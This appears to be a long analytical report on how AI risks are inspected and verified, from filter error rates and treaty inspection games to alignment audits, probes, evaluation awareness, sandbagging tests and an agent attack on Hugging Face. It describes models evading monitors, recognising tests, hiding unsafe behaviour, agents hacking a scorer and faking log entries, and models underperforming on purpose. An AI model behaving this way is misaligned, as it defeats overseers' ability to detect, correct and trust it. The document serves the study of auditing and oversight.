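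The daily totals don't account for attackers who rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven tries. The provider could suspend an account at its first alarm, which would keep the attacker's chance at 10% if the attacker couldn't open another account, but it would also suspend nearly 10,000 innocent users a day. The safety of the service therefore depends on the rules for accounts as well as the filter's error rates.

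An alarm must also come in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that monitor a model's answer as it appears and are meant to go off before the answer degenerates. Alarms that went off at random almost never gave a timely warning, yet they had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90, presumably because failing answers ran longer and gave them more chances to go off. A provider that wants to stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it should therefore measure how early the alarm comes.

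### Making cheating a bad bet

Inspectors can deter violations without catching every one. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger can pay the fare $f$ or risk a fine $b$, and paying is cheaper on average if the probability of a check exceeds $f/b$. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking just over 5% of passengers is enough.

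The same reasoning applies to a state that has signed a treaty. Let $G$ be its gain from undetected cheating, $L$ its loss if caught, and $p$ the probability of detection, and count compliance as zero. On average, cheating brings the state

$$(1-p)G - pL.$$

This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to detect more than 50% of violations. The threshold falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A treaty on AI could be in this last situation if cheating could bring a lasting military lead. Its members could then improve their inspections, increase the penalty or find ways to make cheating less valuable.

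False alarms make deterrence harder because they punish honest states as well. If a false alarm occurs with probability $\alpha$ and costs an honest state $F$, Avenhaus's condition becomes

$$p > \frac{G + \alpha F}{G+L}.$$

If a state gains as much from undetected cheating as it loses when caught, and a false accusation harms it half as much as a true one, a 20% false alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 50% to 55%. False alarms also discourage the inspector from inspecting, because inspections produce nothing else when every state complies. If the inspector stops, states benefit from cheating again. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance what false alarm rate it will accept.

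The formula leaves out whether inspectors can prove a violation. A state suffers the loss $L$ only if others believe the accusation and act on it. If inspectors detect 80% of violations but can prove only half of those without revealing secrets, the relevant probability is 40%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires verification to work against states determined to hide violations, while protecting models, data and code from theft. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%.

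### What nuclear inspectors aim for

Nuclear inspectors have faced these choices for decades. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that in 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the amount of material that matters, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not as requirements.

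The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency sets detection targets for each state according to how that state could obtain the material. The glossary gives the example of a check with a 50% probability of detecting gross defects in fresh fuel, meaning items missing all or most of their declared material. It recommends a very small false alarm probability, such as 1%, though teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) put the figure at 5%.

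A 50% detection rate would be alarmingly low for a single test for hidden goals. In an inspection, the same rate can still deter a state that would lose more if caught than it would gain if undetected, especially if inspectors return. Four independent inspections with a 50% chance each would catch a continuing violation about 94% of the time.

The glossary also explains how many items inspectors should check. If a store has $N$ items, a cheater must empty at least $D$ of them to obtain a significant quantity, and inspectors accept a miss probability $\beta$, they need to check about

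$$n = N(1-\beta^{1/D})$$

items. Take 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so that a cheater must empty four. Inspectors need to check 16 containers for a 50% chance of detection, 44 for 90% and 69 for 99%.

AI inspectors cannot use this method unchanged, because it requires a countable stock and a smallest dangerous amount. A model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, and a single one might trigger a hidden goal. If only one does ($D = 1$), the formula requires inspectors to check 90% of all possible inputs for a 90% chance of finding it.

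Even with plutonium, the method depends on assumptions about how people cheat. For example, a cheater might take a little from many containers, which is harder to measure. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested the standard assumption that all defects are equal, and its results suggested that partial-defect measurements are considerably more complex than that.

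Measurements accurate to within 1% can also fail to reveal missing plutonium in a large plant. Cochran considers a pilot plant that each year processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel containing about 800 kg of plutonium. Its books typically fail to balance by 0.5–1%, or 4–8 kg, so up to one significant quantity could go missing every year without standing out from ordinary error.

Detection can also come too late. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7–10 days, but when Cochran wrote, its goal was to detect a diversion of such material within one month. He thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the deadline for useful detection the critical time, and any standard for AI inspections needs such a deadline too.

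Inspections help honest states as well as catch dishonest ones. In an information booklet, the IAEA describes itself as an objective international auditor and notes that distrust between states can be a motive for acquiring nuclear weapons. A detection probability just high enough to deter cheating may be too low to reassure a nervous neighbor, who wants to know how likely it is that a state that passes inspection is complying.

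### Training against the detector

In Munich, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus's model predicts that fines will cover the full cost, and the city checked passengers about as often as he recommends. One reason he gives for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before a check.

Models can detect when they are being inspected. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misalignment rate in Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognized them as tests and chose the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

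Training can defeat a detector even if the model has no internal representation of it. When training penalizes a model for triggering a deception probe, the deception may only move elsewhere in the activations. Training tends to produce this result instead of honesty if it is easier to reach. The cat probe from the previous section shows how small the change can be. The sleeping kitten scored 0.46, above the cutoff of 0.345. If training shifts the three activations from (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.52, 0.23, 0.24), the score falls to 0.337 and the probe no longer detects the cat. Later layers can learn to treat the shifted activations as a cat, so the model's behavior can stay the same.

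Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned to get around a monitor. The model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loan. The training data rewarded a bias toward certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which preserved the bias without triggering the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was a simple reflex and not a plan to deceive, which is still worrying because it would mean that a model can escape detection without scheming.

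Tests on models that have not adapted to a detector overstate how well it will work on models trained against it. The original test cases contained both obvious and well-hidden deception, but training removes the kinds the detector catches and leaves the kinds it misses. If 90 of 100 deceptive models trigger the detector and training corrects all 90, the detector catches none of the 10 that are still deceptive.

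Even a developer who never uses the detector in training can get a similar result by training new models until one passes. If a training method produces models with a hidden goal 99% of the time, the test described earlier would catch most of them, but the first model to pass would still have a hidden goal about 91% of the time.

Developers can reduce the problem by reserving some detectors for final inspections and keeping the results out of training. They can also ask a separate team to train models to evade each detector, then report the detector's accuracy on those models. Making a detector more interpretable does not seem to be enough. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

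### What each use requires

In civil courts, a claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not, meaning its probability is above 50%. The formula $F/(F+M)$ gives the same threshold when wrongly finding for either side is equally bad. A flag that is right 15% of the time is far below this threshold. But a court usually examines a model after it has done harm, when a defect is more likely. If half of the models that cause a certain kind of harm have a hidden goal, the same flag is right about 95% of the time.

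The table compares this standard with the demands of the other uses. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance on a test of ability.

| Use | Most important error | How the target may adapt | Who must be convinced | What the inspection must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that may have a hidden goal | A miss, which may be final | By recognizing tests, or through training against the detector | The developer and any regulator | A remaining risk below $F/(F+M)$, with accuracy measured on models trained to evade detection |
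| Ruling out a dangerous capability | A miss | By sandbagging | The developer and any regulator | A credible limit on what a skilled user could get from the model |
| Filtering misuse | False alarms in routine traffic, misses for the worst requests | Users rephrase and try again | The provider | Very few false alarms, a timely response, and layers that fail in different ways |
| Verifying a treaty | A miss invites cheating, and a false alarm punishes honesty | States hide violations | Rival governments | Provable detection with probability above $(G+\alpha F)/(G+L)$, in time to respond and without exposing secrets |
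| Deciding a civil claim | Both errors about equally | Developers may train against known methods before any harm occurs | A court | A probability above 50% on all the evidence |
| Explaining an institution's decision | A plausible but false explanation | Training may favor explanations that please people | The person affected and whoever hears the appeal | An explanation that correctly predicts which changed facts would change the decision |

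## Looking for hidden goals

Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for. Someone who inspects a model for a hidden goal doesn't know what the goal might be, when the model would act on it, or whether there is one. Researchers call this kind of search an alignment audit. Suppose a model praises any work that employees of one company show it, however bad, and gives everyone else honest criticism. An auditor could find this out in six steps:

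1. Form hypotheses. The auditor collects suspicions from the training data, users' complaints and the faults of earlier models. One suspicion is that the model favors certain users.
2. Probe behavior. The auditor submits the same weak essay hundreds of times and changes only how the user introduces themselves.
3. Read the written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A remark there that the user works for the company would support the suspicion.
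4. Inspect the internals. A probe, for example, can show whether the model represents the company while it judges the essay.
5. Intervene. The auditor suppresses that representation while the model runs. If honest criticism returns, the representation helped to cause the praise.
6. Report what remains unexamined, such as languages and long conversations that nobody tried, and anything the developer withheld.

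Even a careful developer's tests will miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

### Planting goals to test the auditors

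Auditors of a commercial model rarely learn whether they were right, because nobody knows what goals it has. Researchers get around this by planting a goal themselves. In one exercise, three of four human teams found the planted goal, but people who have seen the answer can't repeat the exercise. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviors.

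Some of these behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model leans toward Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. A third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, much like the model in the example above.

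All 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviors, started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had displayed the behavior. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions and trained the models to stop, again in two ways. The milder training used rewritten answers that didn't reveal the behavior. The harsher training also penalized the original confessions.

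The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with its target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and each setting, so each figure below is based on 896 investigations.

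| What the investigator had | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
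| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target receives raw text without the usual chat format and continues it. The second tool makes the target write what a user might say next. Both can reveal things the target has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The helper was effective because it wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results.

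Five of the tools worked on the target's internals. On models given the milder training against confessions, these tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average if the models had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% if they had learned from conversations. On models given the harsher training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group. The best internal tools were a verbalizer, which describes activations in words, and a steering direction derived from confessions.

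Text completion with a helper, the best behavioral tool, was just as uneven. It found the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations of the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its rate for the models that had learned from conversations works out to only about 31%. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

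Even the 58% success rate is generous, because an investigation counts as a success if one of ten guesses is right. A real auditor might also have to check nine wrong guesses. And because every model had a planted behavior, AuditBench measures how often the investigator misses a hidden behavior, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. Without that false-positive rate, nobody can work out how far to trust such a report when hidden goals are rare.

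### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Several tools found the right evidence but didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On a model that becomes steadily more excitable during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

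The gap probably arises because tool developers already know which behavior was planted, so they can easily check whether a tool's output points toward it. An auditor has to think of that behavior among many possible ones.

The investigator also made poor use of helpful tools. In two-thirds of the investigations where it had text completion without the helper, it never tried the tool. Other tools misled it. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to follow up on suspicions raised in the summaries. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have. On the group that was easiest to audit, the investigator did 5 points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

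An internal tool could still make a difference. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about policy. But with each of two behavioral tools it succeeded in 15. The researchers had also used this model while developing the tools. For the models that favor Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. When the investigator made these models write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two models with milder training.

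### What the behavioral tools' victory means

The behavioral tools may have done better partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviors. Text completion prompts a model to produce documents like those in its training data, and it worked best on models that had just been trained on 40,000 documents about their own behavior. If a model developed a goal by accident, because training rewarded success and it learned an unwelcome way to succeed, its training data would contain no such documents, and the same tools would probably find less.

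Internal tools may also have had an unfair advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that developed over all of training could be more diffuse. So the benchmark may overstate how well both kinds of tool would find a real hidden goal. It is better evidence of how the tools rank against each other, but even the ranking may not hold for other models, since the main results come from one base model and one rather weak investigator. A more capable investigator might make better use of what internal tools produce.

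A developer choosing tools today should start by generating many varied prompts, which takes few resources, needs no access to activations, and beats every internal tool overall. But AuditBench gave the investigator only one extra tool at a time, so it doesn't show what developers with full access need to know: how much an internal tool would add to the best behavioral one.

### When a model recognizes the test

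The AuditBench models had learned not to confess, but they still displayed their planted behaviors when the investigator found a situation that triggered them. A model that recognized the audit could behave well until it was over. The ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well for this reason may be planning to deceive, or it may only have learned to be cautious with certain kinds of prompt. In either case, the test no longer predicts its ordinary behavior.

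Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $r$ when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognizes a share $a$ of the tests, auditors will measure a rate of

$$(1-a)\,r.$$

If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, and it recognizes nine tests in ten, its measured rate of misbehavior is 1%. Training can therefore improve the score by making the model better at recognizing tests, without reducing how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognize one.

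This complicates an otherwise impressive result in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI, working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. It counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have affected these results. To explain the whole drop in o3, the training would have had to make it recognize about 97% of the tests it had previously mistaken for real tasks. That seems like a lot, so some of the improvement was probably genuine.

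Auditors can try to separate $a$ from $r$ by changing what the model represents about its situation. Anthropic's interventions of this kind raised the misalignment rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 8% but hardly changed how often Claude Mythos Preview deceived. If the Sonnet intervention removed all awareness and nothing else, 8% is an estimate of $r$. If some awareness remained, the true rate could be higher. If the subtracted direction also represented general caution, removing it may have caused some of the misbehavior. Subtracting random directions of the same size would at least show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

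These interventions are imprecise, but no behavioral tool can replace them. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested gives it another chance to behave well, and its written reasoning may not mention the suspicion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that GPT-6 Astra often recognized tests without writing that it had. OpenAI's system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports even more signs of test awareness.

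### How much written reasoning reveals

Written reasoning has been the most useful evidence about models' motives because it is in ordinary language and models often state their intentions in it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and they released tests that measure how much it reveals. OpenAI acknowledged that the results of the anti-scheming training also depended on researchers being able to read and trust what the models wrote.

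That trust requires the model to do its important thinking in writing and not to tailor what it writes to a reader. Both conditions have become less secure. Anthropic said it changed its interpretability research partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The newsletter thezvi predicts that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but acknowledges that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Monitoring has therefore lost only part of its value so far, and no one has shown how quickly the decline will continue.

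According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. An auditor who read only the model's answers would have missed these instructions.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to find out how their test was scored. The obvious explanation had been that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety organizations.

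Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, agents could not get the flag through that weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, and some 700 joined the attack.

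Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to find out about the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face held clues.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They used AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Because these labels overlap, the investigators also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were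 often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

The agents' behavior is stronger evidence for the conclusion than those percentages are. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so stolen solutions would have helped them little. Some set up scripts to send information about the scorer back to the board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. Others gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments for the other agents. These actions fit a search for a general way to fool the scorer.

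The agents also seem to have reasoned fairly openly. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. One wondered whether anyone logged it. This is some reason to trust these agents' reasoning, though a model that expected people to read its reasoning might write differently.

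The investigation relied on AI analysts, a weakness that more transcripts could not have fixed. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the attackers. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying but were not confident that they would have caught one.

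The investigators also could not test the motive by experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. With access, they could have told new agents that nobody would check how they obtained the flag. If the agents had then submitted their computed flags and left Hugging Face alone, the explanation would have much stronger support.

Knowing why the agents attacked also doesn't tell us what goals they learned in training. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, offers a broader explanation in his lectures (Christiano and Wiblin). He argues that current training produces models whose goal is a high score, and that penalizing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. This explains the agents' intense focus on the scorer well, but it fits less easily with agents that gave up their own scores to help others. One researcher told Wijk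 and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training. METR wants future investigations to look for root causes, including the training runs that reinforced the misbehavior. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

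After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November 2026 the company announced agreements with four organizations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each agreement has its own terms.

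| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training records and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests may have missed | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from that run |
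| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and test results, but no right to publish findings about internal models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without further detail, and findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to a full audit for hidden goals. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detectable reasoning, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable signs, finding none in the company's logs would prove little.

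OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain how the conditions limited its work. This right is valuable because readers will at least know what Apollo did not examine.

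Critics say that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Researchers at Nightingale also think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

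The limits on conversation probably hinder an audit most at the start. AuditBench's investigator often failed because it didn't produce the right question, and an employee's passing remark can suggest one. Still, the assessors can examine checkpoints and training records, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not. This gives the assessors a better chance of finding out where a behavior came from.

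### Whether looking inside can find deception

Of the four, only Goodfire has the announced task of analyzing model internals. In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that such analysis, known as interpretability, will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods explain only part of a network, so finding no deception there doesn't rule it out in the rest.

AuditBench supports Nanda's pessimism about the reliability of interpretability, since tools that inspect a model's internals often failed to find even behaviors that researchers had planted. The usual reply is that interpretability is worth having even if it isn't reliable on its own, because it adds an independent line of evidence. Nanda largely accepts this and treats interpretability as one safeguard among several.

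How much internal inspection adds depends on whether it misses the same hidden goals as other methods. Suppose behavioral tests miss 40% of hidden goals and internal inspection misses 70%. If their failures are independent, only 28% go undetected by both. If inspection finds only goals that the behavioral tests also find, 40% still go undetected. AuditBench doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it never combined the two kinds of tool. The best reason to expect some independence is evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes that it is being tested can pass every behavioral test, but an inspector who can detect or suppress that recognition may find what those tests missed.

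An inspection that misses 70% of hidden goals is much more useful when it raises an alarm than when it doesn't. With the 1% base rate and 5% false alarm rate used earlier, an alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal to about 6%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 0.7%.

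## Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that finds no hidden goal in a model still needs to know what the model could do for someone with bad intentions. Suppose the developer tests whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. One successful break-in on a practice network would show that it can. After a hundred failed attempts, the model might still have the capability, because the evaluators may have written poor instructions or left out a useful tool, or the model may have failed on purpose.

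*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, evaluators testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is therefore enough to prove that a model possesses a capability, but proving that it lacks one would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can list them all.

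### From a threshold to a dated claim

In practice evaluators settle for less than proof. They try to put a limit on what a skilled user could get from the model for a stated period, usually in five steps:

1. Define the capability. The developer chooses a level of ability at which it would add safeguards or hold the model back, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided.
2. Build tasks. Evaluators can't test real attacks on real companies, so they write practice tasks and argue that a model below the threshold would fail them.
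3. Elicit hard. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, by prompting, tools or further training.
4. Add a safety margin. The developer acts at a score well below the threshold, to allow for whatever the evaluators missed and users may discover.
5. State the claim and its expiry. The statement names the model version, the tools and the effort spent, and says when or after what change the developer will test again.

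The third step is the hardest to get right. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets in a test and the best score anyone could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test setup if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited them. It cites work by METR in which better elicitation changed the results on certain agentic tasks much more than a newer model version did.

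This makes the safety margin hard to choose. Suppose a model completes 20% of the practice break-ins and the threshold is 50%. The margin is 30 percentage points, but in an experiment described below, training on one worked example raised a model's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements of this kind. The developer mentioned a safety buffer but not which improvements it expected or how it had forecast them. Reasoning models need an especially careful forecast because they often do better with more computation per answer. A user with a larger computing budget than the evaluators may therefore get better results from the model than the tests showed, without any new technique.

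Another problem is that further training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls it elicitation when training only makes behaviors already within the model's reach more reliable, and creation when it extends that reach. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the distinction matters less and evaluators should count both, because users can then do the training themselves.

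### What ten thousand clean tests show

Even when elicitation is perfect, a finite number of tests leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a share $p$ of its uses, and evaluators run $n$ independent tests drawn at random from the same uses. The chance that all of them are clean is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

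$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, the evaluators would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

With 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. In a billion uses, that is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one dangerous answer in a billion uses, the evaluators would need 3 billion clean tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, since in both cases the tests would almost always turn up no dangerous answers. The difference can matter at scale, because a failure with a probability of one in a billion per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion uses.

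The bound rises if the tests aren't independent. Evaluators who run each of 100 prompts 100 times get 10,000 results, but these amount to only about 100 independent tests if the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt. The bound is then 3%, or 30 million dangerous answers in a billion uses. If graders miss half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles.

Evaluators can correct for these faults, but not for users who choose their inputs. The rule assumes that the tests resemble later use, but someone looking for a jailbreak searches for the inputs that random tests miss. Passing any number of random tests therefore doesn't limit how often the model will give dangerous help. Suppose only one input in a trillion makes the model help with an attack. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it. But if one user finds it and posts it online, and 10,000 others copy it, the model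 gives dangerous help 10,000 times.

The assumption also fails if someone finds a better way to elicit the model's capabilities after the test. The bound applies only to the model with the prompts and tools that the evaluators used. If someone connects the model to a better hacking tool a month later, the combination has a new failure rate, which the evaluators haven't measured. The bound also doesn't apply if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

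### Models that hide an ability

A low score may also come from sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden ability they could verify. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to give the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

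For tasks that required long answers, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the model's ability on other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognize good answers, rewarding the model for those answers often worked too. Poor examples were less effective, no matter how many the researchers used. This seriously limits the method for the most dangerous capabilities, because nobody can write a good example of something no human knows how to do.

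In these experiments the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that had learned to imitate a smaller model with 8 billion. Cedar did this on many tasks, but Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces. Oak performed normally when the indentation was two spaces.

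The other three models were harmless but designed to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it seemed too weak for its size.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and apply probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it said it would confidently deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. The rules did encourage the team to exaggerate its confidence, since it needed to be at least 90% sure of each sandbagger to win.

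| Method | On the sandbaggers | On the harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | No suspicious examples from Cedar, some from Oak | Many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Oak gained 8 points on hacking; Cedar gained less than Yew | Gains as large or larger, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Probes for deception | High scores for Cedar on many tests, but no use on Oak | Double negatives set them off |
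| Training on one correct answer | Full recovery of both, though the team tried it on Oak only after the game | Occasional gains of about 10 points |

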